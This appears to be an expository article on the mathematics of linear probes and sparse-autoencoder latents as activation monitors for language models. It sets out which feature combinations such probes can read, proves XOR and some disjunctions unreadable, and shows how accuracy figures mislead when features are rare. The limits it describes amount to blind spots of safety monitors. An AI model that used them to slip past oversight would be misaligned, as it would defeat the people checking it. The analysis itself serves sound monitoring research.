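# Which Boolean Functions of Features Linear Probes and Sparse Dictionaries Can Detect in Neural Activations

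## What do probes and dictionaries read from a network's activations?

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation vector, where d is usually a few thousand. This vector holds much of what the model has computed about the text so far, so researchers examine it to find out whether the model has detected some property of its input. They commonly use two tools. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the d numbers, with weights fitted to labelled examples of one chosen property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary trained without labels to describe each activation vector using a few of its many thousands of entries. Both tools depend on weighted sums, which can add up evidence for a property. It is less obvious whether a weighted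 sum can detect that two properties are present together, or that exactly one of them is.

This question matters in practice because probes are used for monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has found that linear probes catch attempts to get round a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. But a monitor may need to detect a combination of parts that are each harmless alone. Code that encrypts a folder or deletes old backups is ordinary, but a program that does both on a stranger's computer and then demands money is ransomware. A monitor that flagged each part separately would raise far too many false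 alarms. Kramár and colleagues report a related difficulty, which is that harmful cyber prompts look very much like common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems.

### Features as directions

Here, a feature is a property of the input that is either on (1) or off (0), such as the text being in French or mentioning a bank. The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularised the current vocabulary, considers three working definitions without firmly adopting any. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function of the text alone, which exists whether or not any model represents it. This definition suits questions about combinations, because "in French and about a bank" then counts as a feature even if no model gives it a direction of its own.

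Number the features from 1 to m and write their values as a list b of zeros and ones. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, model the activation vector as

a = Φb = b₁φ₁ + b₂φ₂ + … + bₘφₘ

where φᵢ, the i-th column of the matrix Φ, is the direction of feature i in the d-dimensional activation space. Each feature that is on adds its direction to the total, and each feature that is off adds nothing. They also assume sparsity: at most s of the m features are on for any one input, with s much smaller than both d and m. Most passages, after all, concern very few of the things a passage could concern.

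The equation a = Φb is an idealisation of real activations. Features vary in strength, and some do not lie along a single direction. For example, according to studies collected in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The equation is still good enough to show what weighted sums can and cannot do.

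If m is no larger than d, the feature directions can all be perpendicular. In superposition, m exceeds d, so some directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training small networks to compress twenty artificial features into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it began to store more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. This overlap caused interference, the error in reading one feature that other active features cause. Interference is tolerable when features are rare, because a feature that is seldom active seldom disturbs the others.

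Suppose three features are represented in a plane by unit vectors φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ at 120 degrees to one another, so that the inner product of any two is −1/2. The activation a is the sum of the vectors for the features that are on. Suppose we read feature 1 by taking the inner product of a with φ₁. If only feature 1 is on, the score is 1. If feature 2 is also on, the score falls to 1/2. If all three are on, the vectors cancel and a is zero, just as it is when all three are off, so no method can distinguish those two inputs from a alone. Sparsity removes this ambiguity, because with at most two features on, the seven possible inputs give seven different vectors.

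### Combinations of features

A Boolean function takes a list of zeros and ones and returns a zero or a one. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) is the standard textbook. Two features have four possible settings, and a function can return either value for each, so there are sixteen Boolean functions of two features, three of which matter most here.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | AND | OR | XOR |
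|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND, OR and XOR all extend to k features. AND (conjunction) is on only when all k features are on, and OR is on when at least one is. Parity is on when an odd number of the features are on, so XOR is the parity of two features. The function "at least t of k" is on when t or more of the features are on. It includes OR (t = 1) and AND (t = k), with majority vote in between. All these functions depend only on how many of the k features are on. As that count rises from 0 to k, "at least t of k" switches once, from off to on, while parity switches at every step.

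### Three readers

A linear probe computes a score w·a + c from the activation vector, where w is a list of d weights and c a constant, and reports "on" if the score exceeds a threshold. Geometrically, it divides activation space with a flat boundary, a hyperplane. (For a prompt of many tokens, the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues test averages the scores over all of them.) Substituting a = Φb shows what such a probe does to the features:

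w·a + c = b₁(w·φ₁) + b₂(w·φ₂) + … + bₘ(w·φₘ) + c

So a weighted sum of activations is also a weighted sum of features, but superposition limits which feature weights a probe can have. The probe's d activation weights determine all m feature weights, so when m exceeds d, most sets of feature weights are impossible.

The second reader is a single unit of an SAE, called a latent. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the equations for the SAEs they train on the Qwen3 models. Each latent has an encoder direction, a threshold and a decoder direction. It takes the inner product of the activation vector with its encoder direction and adds a constant. If the result exceeds the threshold, the latent outputs it; otherwise it outputs zero. To reconstruct the activation vector, the SAE multiplies each latent's decoder direction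 by its output, then sums the results and adds a constant vector. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the number of active latents. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, He and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, used an SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 512,000 latents, of which 64, or about one in 8,000, are active per token.

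Used as an on/off detector, a latent of this kind is a linear probe whose direction was learned without anyone specifying the property it should detect. TopK, a popular design, is an exception because it keeps the k highest-scoring latents and sets the rest to zero, so whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' scores. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE with TopK but switched to a fixed threshold for probing, which let them compute each latent independently.

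Writers disagree about whether SAEs are linear readers. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, counts them as linear because applying a threshold or a similar increasing function to a weighted sum does not let it separate anything it could not separate before. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe the same encoders as nonlinear. Much of the disagreement comes from describing different objects. With fixed thresholds, each latent has a flat boundary, but the full list of latent outputs is a nonlinear function of the activation vector.

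That difference matters for the third reader, a linear probe on SAE latents, because its inputs are the latents' thresholded outputs instead of the raw activations. Since dictionaries are so large, builders usually select latents first. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) takes the latents at the last token of each prompt, ranks them by how far their average output differs between prompts with and without the property, and trains the probe on a small number of the top-ranked latents. Tillman and Mossing rank latents in a similar way, after taking each latent's maximum over the tokens, and found that keeping about 1,000 worked well across their tasks. Such a probe is a weighted sum of thresholded weighted sums, which is the form of a neural network with one hidden layer. It is therefore not limited to a single flat boundary in activation space, but it can use only the latents in the dictionary.

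### Representation and access

The equation a = Φb describes how a network stores features, but it does not guarantee that a weighted sum of the activations can recover them. Garg and colleagues use "linear representation" to mean that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. They use "linear accessibility" to mean that each feature i has a probe vector rᵢ whose inner product with the activation vector equals the feature's value, at least approximately. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a consequence of linear representation, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues complain that others routinely do the same.

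The gap shows up when one writes out the score:

rᵢ·a = bᵢ(rᵢ·φᵢ) + the sum of bⱼ(rᵢ·φⱼ) over every other feature j

For a perfect reading, rᵢ·φᵢ must equal 1 and every other product must equal 0. The feature directions themselves need not be perpendicular. Suppose "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (1, 1), which are 45° apart. The probe vector (1, −1) reads "cat" without interference from "happy" because it is perpendicular to the "happy" direction, and (0, 1) likewise reads "happy" without interference from "cat". A probe may therefore need to read a feature along a different direction from the one the network writes it along, which is why an SAE latent has separate encoder and decoder directions.

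This remedy fails when there are more features (m) than dimensions (d). If the probe vectors are the rows of a matrix R, reading every feature perfectly requires RΦ to be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But RΦ has rank at most d, because Φ maps the features into d dimensions. Some interference therefore remains, and keeping it small for every sparse input requires many more dimensions for a linear reader than for a nonlinear one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically. A boundary that is flat in the space of feature values can become curved when projected into activation space, and no linear probe can reproduce a curved boundary.

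There are also two standards for "approximately." Hänni and colleagues call a feature weakly linearly represented, or linearly separable, if there is a direction along which every input that has the feature scores higher than every input that lacks it. Their stricter standard requires the score to be within ε of the feature's true value (0 or 1) on every input. When ε is at most 1/2, the strict standard implies the weak one, because a threshold at 1/2 classifies every input correctly.

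The three arrows in the plane show how much the standards can differ. If at most two features are on and we read feature 1 with φ₁, the score is 1 or 1/2 when the feature is on and 0, −1/2 or −1 when it is off. A threshold at 1/4 always classifies the feature correctly, but the score can differ from the feature's value by as much as 1. Multiplying the score by 2/3 and adding 1/3 reduces the worst error to 1/3, and no other weighted sum plus a constant does better.

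Separation is enough for a monitor that only raises an alarm, provided the margin (the distance between the threshold and the nearest score on either side) is wide enough to survive noise. A later layer that computes with the feature needs more than separation. Hänni and colleagues point out that a single neuron can compute AND by taking x₁ + x₂ − 1 and replacing a negative result with zero, which gives 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. If the neuron receives scores that are each within ε of the truth, their sum is within 2ε, and setting negative values to zero cannot enlarge the error, so the output is within 2ε of the true AND. Hänni and colleagues also prove that when the features are merely separable, their AND may not be separable even after another layer of neurons.

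If a neuron like this in an earlier layer has computed "1 and 2" and written the result along its own direction, the conjunction is one more entry in b, and a linear probe can test for it as it would for any other feature. Otherwise, the probe must itself combine the separate directions of features 1 and 2.

Lee and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained linear probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The probes told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99% in a middle layer. Colour is the XOR of two features, "belongs to the player about to move" and "white is about to move", because a stone is black exactly when one of them is true and the other is false. The model evidently represented ownership along a direction that a weighted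 sum could pick up, but represented colour this way much less clearly. What a probe finds in a real network thus depends both on which functions a weighted sum can detect and on what earlier layers have already computed. The first is easier to settle alone, using features that each have a clean direction and that no layer has yet combined.

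## Which functions can a linear probe read when features do not interfere?

Take a function of k features whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and assume that all 2ᵏ settings of those features can occur. Perpendicular directions cause no interference, and they allow a probe to have any feature weights at all. To give each feature i the weight vᵢ, set w = v₁φ₁ + … + vₖφₖ, because w·φᵢ then equals vᵢ exactly. The probe's score is

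s = c + v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + … + vₖbₖ

A linear probe's output is a polynomial of degree at most 1 in the features, so no term multiplies two features together. More training data or a better fitting method can change the constant and the weights, but neither can add a product term such as b₁b₂.

Researchers worked out most of the consequences in the 1960s, when they called this device the perceptron, a pattern-recognising machine associated with Frank Rosenblatt. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) describes a machine that makes decisions by adding up evidence from many small tests. Those tests mostly depended on a few points of a picture, whereas here each test is whether one feature is on.

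### Reading an exact value

Suppose first that the score itself must equal the function's value, 0 or 1, on every input. Turning on feature i changes the score by vᵢ, whatever the other features are. The score is 0 or 1 both before and after, so vᵢ can only be −1, 0 or 1. If two weights were non-zero, switching both features from their lower-scoring setting to their higher-scoring one would raise the score by 2, which is impossible. So at most one weight is non-zero, and the function is a constant, a single feature or the negation of a single feature. There are 2k + 2 such functions, or six of the sixteen possible functions when k = 2.

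A linear probe can approximate some other functions, but poorly. If n of the k features are on, the score n/k − (k − 1)/(2k) is always within (k − 1)/(2k) of the k-way AND. The largest error is therefore 1/4 for two features and 2/5 for five, compared with 1/2 for answering 1/2 every time. No other weights do better, because the average score of the k inputs with exactly one feature off is always 1/k times the all-off score plus (k − 1)/k times the all-on score. If the all-off input scores close to 0 and the all-on input scores close to 1, that average is close to (k − 1)/k, although the AND is 0 on all k of those inputs.

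For XOR, answering 1/2 every time is already the best that a linear score can do. Any degree-1 score of two features satisfies

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)

because both sides equal 2c + v₁ + v₂. The values of XOR add up to 0 on the left and 2 on the right. The errors on the four inputs must therefore add up to at least 2, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

### Reading through a threshold

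A monitor that only raises an alarm needs the score to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The functions a probe can read this way are, by definition, the linear threshold functions, which are on exactly when some weighted sum of the features exceeds some constant.

A linear probe can read many useful rules. When every weight is 1, the score is n, the number of active features. OR is then n > 1/2, AND is n > k − 1/2, and "at least t of k", which includes majority vote, is n > t − 1/2. Negative weights can express exceptions, so "feature 1 but not feature 2" is b₁ − b₂ > 1/2. Unequal weights let some features count for more. For example, 2b₁ + b₂ + b₃ > 3/2 means "feature 1, or both 2 and 3".

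XOR does not qualify. Move the threshold into the constant c, so that the probe reports "on" when its score is above 0. Reading XOR would then require four inequalities:

- both features off: c ≤ 0
- only feature 1 on: c + v₁ > 0
- only feature 2 on: c + v₂ > 0
- both features on: c + v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives 2c + v₁ + v₂ > 0. Adding the first and last gives 2c + v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0, so no choice of weights works. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) gives the same kind of contradiction for the negation of XOR, "both or neither".

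This result rules out many larger functions too. Holding some features fixed changes only the constant in the probe's score, which stays linear in the other features. So a probe cannot read any function that reduces to XOR when all but two of its features are fixed. Parity reduces to XOR when the other features are off. "Exactly t of k", with t strictly between 0 and k, reduces to XOR when t − 1 of the other features are on and k − t − 1 are off, because the function is then on only if exactly one of the remaining two features is on.

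Minsky and Papert give a more general reason for every function that depends only on the count n. Reordering the features leaves such a function unchanged, so if a probe reads it, averaging the probe's weights over all orderings gives an equal-weight probe that also reads it. The new probe's score is linear in n, so it crosses a threshold at most once. Apart from the constants, the only readable functions of the count are therefore "at least t" and "at most t". "Exactly t" switches on and then off as n rises, which takes a degree-2 score such as 1/2 − (n − t)². Parity of k features switches k times, and Minsky and Papert proved that it needs degree k.

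A single linear probe cannot read some functions even though they contain no XOR. One example is a monitor for two dangerous pairs of features, which should fire on "1 and 2, or 3 and 4". No single probe computes this function exactly, even though turning on another feature never switches it off. For any probe, the score with only 1 and 2 on, plus the score with only 3 and 4 on, equals the score with only 1 and 3 on, plus the score with only 2 and 4 on. The monitor should fire on both inputs in the first sum and on neither in the second, which is a contradiction for the same reason as before. The best single probe gets fifteen of the sixteen inputs right. One such probe, 2b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃ + b₄ > 7/2, misses only the input with just 3 and 4 on. Two separate probes, one for each pair, compute the function exactly if the alarm sounds when either fires.

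Combining threshold functions can thus produce a function that is not a threshold function and requires a polynomial of much higher degree. Minsky and Papert take three equal groups of features, A, B and C. "More of A than of C are on" is a threshold function, and so is "more of B than of C are on". They prove that the polynomial degree needed to represent the AND of the two grows without limit as the groups grow.

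How common are threshold functions? For small k, mathematicians have counted them.

| Features | Boolean functions | Linear threshold functions | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

A linear probe can read every Boolean function of two features except XOR and its negation, but almost none of the functions of five features. These proportions make linear probes look worse than they are, because people don't choose functions at random. The rules they tend to write down, such as "all of these", "most of these" or "this unless that", are usually threshold functions, which a linear probe can read.

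### How much room the threshold has

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert treat it as fairly well known that few Boolean functions are threshold functions. They thought people had overlooked that some threshold functions need weights of such different sizes that no simple analogue device could store them all. For a probe, the corresponding quantity is the margin between the threshold and the scores nearest to it. We fix the length of the weight vector at 1 to make margins comparable, because doubling every weight would double the margin.

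The best margin for a k-way AND is 1/(2√k). Turning off feature i in the all-on input makes the AND false and lowers the probe's score by vᵢ. The threshold must lie between these two scores, at least the margin away from each, so every vᵢ must be at least twice the margin. The squares of the k weights add up to 1, so the smallest weight is at most 1/√k and the margin is at most 1/(2√k). A probe with equal weights and a threshold halfway between the two scores achieves this margin.

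| Features in the AND | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best margin | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The margin shrinks slowly as an AND includes more features. A ten-way AND has about a third of the margin of a single feature, and without noise a linear probe can read a function with any positive margin.

Rules with exceptions to exceptions are much harder. Suppose feature 1 turns the alarm on, feature 2 cancels it, feature 3 turns it back on, and so on, so the highest-numbered feature that is on decides the answer. O'Donnell gives rules of this type, called decision lists, as examples of linear threshold functions. But each weight must outweigh all the earlier ones with the opposite sign. Measured in units of twice the margin, the sizes of the weights must be at least 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, following the Fibonacci sequence. With twenty features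 and a weight vector of length 1, the margin is below 0.00006, compared with 0.11 for a twenty-way AND.

### The Fourier expansion

Whether a function is a threshold function is a yes-or-no matter. One can also ask how much of a function a linear score captures, and the Fourier expansion answers this for any Boolean function. The algebra is simpler if we write each feature as xᵢ = 1 − 2bᵢ, which is +1 when the feature is off and −1 when it is on, and write the function's output in the same way. Multiplying features then gives their parity, because a product of such numbers is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1. In particular,

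XOR = x₁x₂

AND takes a little more work. It equals +1 everywhere except where both features are on. The expression (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)/4 equals 1 at that one input and 0 at the other three, so subtracting twice this expression from 1 gives AND:

AND = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)/2 = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

The same method expands every Boolean function into a weighted sum of parities: a constant, single features, products of two features, and so on. O'Donnell shows that each function has only one such expansion.

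The coefficients are most useful when inputs are uniform, meaning that each feature is on half the time, independently of the others. The product of two different parities then averages to zero, so the terms are uncorrelated. The variance of the function is therefore the sum of its squared coefficients, excluding the constant, and the least-squares linear fit is the constant plus the single-feature terms of the expansion. The linear share, the fraction of the variance that this fit explains, is then the sum of the squared single-feature coefficients divided by the variance.

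For the two-way AND, the three non-constant coefficients all have size 1/2. Two of them belong to single features, so the linear share is 2/3. For XOR, the linear share is zero because the only term is the product of the two features.

The k-way AND is just as simple if we code its output as 0 and 1 again, which does not change the linear share. The output is then the product of the k factors (1 − xᵢ)/2. Multiplying these out gives 2ᵏ terms, one for each subset of the features, with coefficients all of size 1/2ᵏ. Of the 2ᵏ − 1 non-constant terms, only k contain a single feature, so the linear share is k/(2ᵏ − 1). OR has the same share because it is AND with "on" and "off" swapped in both the inputs and the output.

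The majority of three features has the expansion ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃, with a linear share of 3/4. O'Donnell shows that the share for majority votes falls as the number of features grows, but only to 2/π, or about 64%. The same calculation gives the other entries here:

| Function | Linear share, uniform inputs | Linear threshold function? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | 75% | Yes |
| AND of 2 | 67% | Yes |
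| At least 4 of 5 | 51% | Yes |
| AND of 3 | 43% | Yes |
| AND of 5 | 16% | Yes |
| "1 and 2" or "3 and 4" | 57% | No |
| Exactly 1 of 3 | 20% | No |
| Parity of 2 or more | 0% | No |

### Poor fits and good classifiers

A function's linear share does not determine whether a linear probe with a threshold can read it. A probe can perfectly read the five-way AND, whose linear share is 16%, but not "1 and 2, or 3 and 4", whose linear share is 57%.

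The best linear fit to the five-way AND shows how this can happen. If n is the number of features that are on, the fit is (n − 2)/16. It gives 3/16 when all five features are on, where the true value is 1, and 2/16 when four are on, where the true value is 0. These are very bad estimates, because a straight line in n cannot stay flat from 0 to 4 and then jump. Least squares penalises the distance from the true value on every input, but a classifier only needs the scores to be in the right order. The all-on input still has the highest score, so a threshold between 2/16 and 3/16 classifies all 32 inputs correctly.

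The probe also needs the right threshold. The best linear fit to a k-way AND has a maximum score of (k + 1)/2ᵏ, which is below 1/2 for four or more features. With that many features, a probe fitted by least squares to labels of 0 and 1 would never fire if its threshold were left at 1/2, and someone might wrongly conclude that the conjunction was unreadable.

XOR has a linear share of zero, yet a threshold on the count n gets three of the four cases right. The rule "n exceeds 1/2" is correct except when both features are on, so its accuracy is 75% if the four cases are equally common. This rule is OR, which is not a linear function of the features even though it is computed by thresholding a linear score. Its expansion is −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂. The threshold introduces the last term, which is correlated with XOR.

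With four equally common cases, accuracy can only be a multiple of 25%, and the four inequalities rule out 100%. So a linear probe can reach at most 75% on balanced XOR when the features have separate directions and no earlier layer has combined them. 75% is therefore the right baseline for experiments on XOR in real models. A probe accuracy of 70% is not evidence that the model has computed the XOR, even though it is well above chance. Accuracy clearly above 75% needs another explanation.

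Fitted probes may not reach the baseline. On perfectly balanced XOR data, least squares and logistic regression (the usual way to train a probe) both give every feature a weight of zero. When the training sample has small accidental imbalances, these determine the decision boundary. Every threshold function of two features agrees with XOR on one, two or three of the four inputs, so accuracy on balanced test data could be 25%, 50% or 75%.

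The best accuracy falls slowly as the parity includes more features. Suppose we sort the inputs into pairs that differ only in feature i. The two inputs in a pair have opposite parity, so a probe that gives both the same output is correct on exactly one. To do better than 50%, the probe's output has to differ within many pairs, for every choice of i. A linear score cannot be that sensitive to every feature at once. O'Donnell proves that majority votes have the greatest total sensitivity of any threshold function, so the best threshold function for an odd number of features is a majority vote or its negation. The best accuracy is 75% for three features, 69% for four or five, and about 59% for twenty.

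### What the low-degree terms determine

A threshold function is uniquely determined by its linear part, even when most of the function lies outside that part, as with a five-way AND. Chow (1961), in *On the characterization of threshold functions*, proved that k + 1 counts are enough to identify a threshold function of k features: the number of inputs on which the function is on and, for each feature, the number of those inputs on which that feature is also on. No other Boolean function, threshold or not, has the same counts. These counts carry the same information as the linear part's constant and single-feature coefficients.

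O'Donnell gives a short proof that no other Boolean function has the same constant and single-feature coefficients as a threshold function. Let f be a threshold function with outputs of ±1, and let L be a degree-1 score that is never zero and always has the same sign as f. Let g be any Boolean function with outputs of ±1 and the same constant and single-feature coefficients as f. On every input, f·L equals the absolute value of L, and g·L equals either that value or its negative, so f·L is never smaller than g·L. Because L has degree 1, the averages of f·L and g·L over all inputs depend only on the coefficients that f and g share, so the two averages are equal. This is possible only if f·L and g·L are equal on every input. Since L is never zero, f and g must be the same function.

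Chow's theorem gives a second proof that a linear probe cannot read XOR. XOR is on for two inputs, and each feature is on in one of them. The same is true of "both or neither". Because these two different functions have the same counts, the theorem implies that neither is a threshold function.

The theorem means that simple averages contain enough information to identify the target if it is a threshold function and the inputs are uniform. Turning those averages into a working probe is harder. According to Chow, they give the signs of the weights and their order by size, but not the sizes themselves. In *The Chow Parameters Problem*, O'Donnell and Servedio note that no efficient method of reconstructing the function from these averages had been found since 1961, and they give a randomised method that reconstructs it approximately.

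By a related theorem, the constant and single-feature terms of a threshold function make up at least half of its total weight, which is the sum of all its squared coefficients. This sum is 1 when outputs are ±1. The proof in O'Donnell starts from the same product f·L. The argument is simplest when L has no constant term. In that case, the average of f·L is the average size of L, and it is at most √W times the root-mean-square size of L, where W is the weight of f's constant and single-feature terms. By Khintchine's inequality, a result about sums with random signs, the average size of L is at least 1/√2 times its root-mean-square size. So √W is at least 1/√2, and W is at least 1/2.

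The best possible constant is unknown. *A Robust Khintchine Inequality, and Algorithms for Computing Optimal Constants* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio) dates the bound of 1/2 to 1994 and reports a conjecture by Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm that the true minimum is 2/π, or about 0.637, the value that majority votes approach as the number of inputs grows. *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound* (Fang and Wang, 2026) improves the proven bound to 0.551 and describes the conjecture as still open.

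A function that violates the bound is not a threshold function, but one that satisfies it may not be a threshold function either. Parity has no weight at degrees 0 and 1, and "exactly 1 of 3" has only a quarter of its weight there, so both violate the bound. The function "1 and 2, or 3 and 4" has 58% of its weight there and satisfies the bound, although no linear probe can read it.

The bound also does not guarantee that a threshold function has a large linear share, because the constant counts towards the half. The five-way AND has 90% of its weight at degrees 0 and 1, but 88% is in the constant and only 2% is in the single-feature terms. The constant is so large because all five features are on together for only one input in 32, even when each is on half the time.

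## How does the answer change when features are rare?

The linear shares so far are for features that are each on half the time, but few features of text are that common. In the GPT-4o dictionary that Tillman and Mossing used, the average latent is active on about one token in 8,000. Suppose instead that each feature is on with a small probability p, independently of the others, and that the feature directions are still perpendicular.

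Making features rare does not change which functions a linear probe can read. The proofs compare scores on individual inputs, and every setting of the features still occurs, however rarely. A probe with a threshold can therefore still read AND but not XOR. The linear share does change, because it is an average over inputs, and rare ones contribute little.

### An expansion for rare features

When features are mostly off, different parities are correlated, so their squared coefficients no longer add up to the variance. The remedy is to rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. Since bᵢ has mean p and variance σ² = p(1 − p), write

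bᵢ = p + σzᵢ

At p = 0.01, zᵢ is about 9.95 when the feature is on and −0.10 when it is off. Chang (2025) uses this form in *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions*, and O'Donnell gives the equivalent for features coded as ±1. Because the features are independent, products of different sets of z's are uncorrelated and have variance 1. So again, every function has a unique expansion in these products, and its best linear fit is the constant plus the single-feature terms.

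For the two-way AND, the substitution gives

b₁b₂ = p² + pσz₁ + pσz₂ + σ²z₁z₂

The single-feature terms contribute 2p²σ² to the variance and the product term contributes σ⁴. The linear share is therefore 2p²/(2p² + σ²), which simplifies to 2p/(1 + p).

In the k-way AND, each of the k single-feature terms has coefficient pᵏ⁻¹σ. The AND is on with probability pᵏ, so its variance is pᵏ(1 − pᵏ), and its linear share is

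k pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ)

XOR equals b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂, because the last term cancels the other two when both features are on. The same substitution gives

XOR = 2p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)σz₁ + (1 − 2p)σz₂ − 2σ²z₁z₂

The single-feature terms now contribute 2(1 − 2p)²σ² and the product term 4σ⁴. Dividing both by 2σ² gives a linear share of

(1 − 2p)²/((1 − 2p)² + 2p(1 − p))

A quicker way to find the coefficient of zᵢ is to multiply σ by the average change in the function when feature i turns on. Turning on feature 1 raises AND by 1 only if feature 2 is on, so the average change is p. It raises XOR by 1 if feature 2 is off and lowers it by 1 if feature 2 is on, so the average change is 1 − 2p. The increases and decreases in XOR cancel at p = 1/2, but hardly at all when p is small.

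### AND and XOR change places

| Function | Linear share, p = 0.5 | Linear share, p = 0.01 | Linear threshold function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of 2 | 67% | 99.5% | Yes |
| AND of 2 | 67% | 2.0% | Yes |
| AND of 3 | 43% | 0.03% | Yes |
| Majority of 3 | 75% | 3.9% | Yes |
| "1 and 2" or "3 and 4" | 57% | 2.0% | No |
| XOR | 0% | 98% | No |
| Exactly 1 of 3 | 20% | 96% | No |
| Parity of 5 | 0% | 92% | No |
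| Feature 2 if 1 is on, otherwise feature 3 | 50% | 98% | No |

XOR rises because rare features seldom coincide, and when they don't coincide, XOR and OR both equal b₁ + b₂. AND falls because it is on only when both features are on.

When features are rare, linear scores fit both AND and XOR with a small mean squared error. A constant score of 0 has an error of p² for AND, and b₁ + b₂ has an error of 4p² for XOR. But the linear share depends on the error relative to the function's variance, which is only about p² for AND and about 2p for XOR.

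Filmus (2014), in *Friedgut-Kalai-Naor theorem for slices of the Boolean cube*, proved that when each feature is on with small probability p, any Boolean function that a linear score approximates with small mean squared error must be close to an OR of some set of features, or to the negation of such an OR. The XOR of two features is close to their OR because the two functions differ only when both features are on, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs. The AND of two features is on for only that same fraction, so it is close to the function that is always off, which counts as an OR of no features.

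The XOR-like functions keep their high linear shares only while inputs rarely have two or more features on. With 100 features at p = 0.01, an average of one feature is on per input, and 26% of inputs have two or more on. The linear share is then only 7% for the parity of the 100 features and 58% for their OR.

### High scores for the wrong function

If two features are each on independently with probability p, the best linear fit to their XOR is 2p² + (1 − 2p)n, where n is the number of features that are on. At p = 0.01, the fit gives about 0, 0.98 and 1.96 for n = 0, 1 and 2, while the true values are 0, 1 and 0. The fit is close when at most one feature is on, but it is off by 1.96 when both are. Both are on in only one input in 10,000, but those inputs account for 98% of the squared error.

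With a threshold at 1/2, this score computes OR. As a detector for XOR, it is 99.99% accurate but wrong whenever both features are on. No linear probe can do better, because every linear probe misclassifies at least one of the four combinations of the two features, and "both on" is the rarest. The highest possible accuracy is thus 1 − p² for p up to 1/2. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* noted that the same rule gets only 75% on balanced data.

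High accuracy can also be misleading for AND, even though a linear probe can detect it. If each of two features is independently on with probability p = 0.01, the best linear fit is pn − p², where n is the number of features that are on. The fit gives 0.0199 when both are on and 0.0099 when one is. As with the five-way AND, the result depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.015 classifies every input correctly, but with a threshold of 1/2 the probe never fires and is still 99.99% accurate.

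Researchers often balance their data to avoid this problem. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes cutting the data to equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so that a probe gains nothing by always predicting the commoner class. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports using 5,000 of each for every concept. Balancing by label does expose the detector that never fires, but it leaves the mix of negatives as it was. For the AND of two features at p = 0.01, 98% of negatives have neither feature on, and only 2% are near misses, with exactly one on. Here is how some wrong detectors score:

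| Target | Detector fires when | Random inputs | Balanced by label | Four settings equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | either feature is on | 99.99% | 99.995% | 75% |
| AND | never | 99.99% | 50% | 75% |
| AND | feature 1 is on | 99.0% | 99.5% | 75% |
| AND | either feature is on | 98.0% | 99.0% | 50% |

Measures other than accuracy can also give a poor detector a high score when features are rare. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests probes for spam and dishonesty on balanced sets. It reports AUC, the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, and recall, the share of positives caught, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If these measures were used for an AND at p = 0.01, a detector of feature 1 alone would have an AUC of 0.995 and catch every positive at a false-positive rate of 0.99%, but 99 of every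 100 alarms on random inputs would be false.

Extra negative examples can help a probe learn a conjunction when positives are rare. In a spam-detection experiment with only one to ten positives, training on 1,750 negatives instead of an equal number of negatives and positives raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. For an AND of two independent features that each occur in 1% of examples, 1,750 random negatives would include about 35 with exactly one of the features. Ten random negatives would include none 82% of the time, so the probe could not learn that one feature is not enough.

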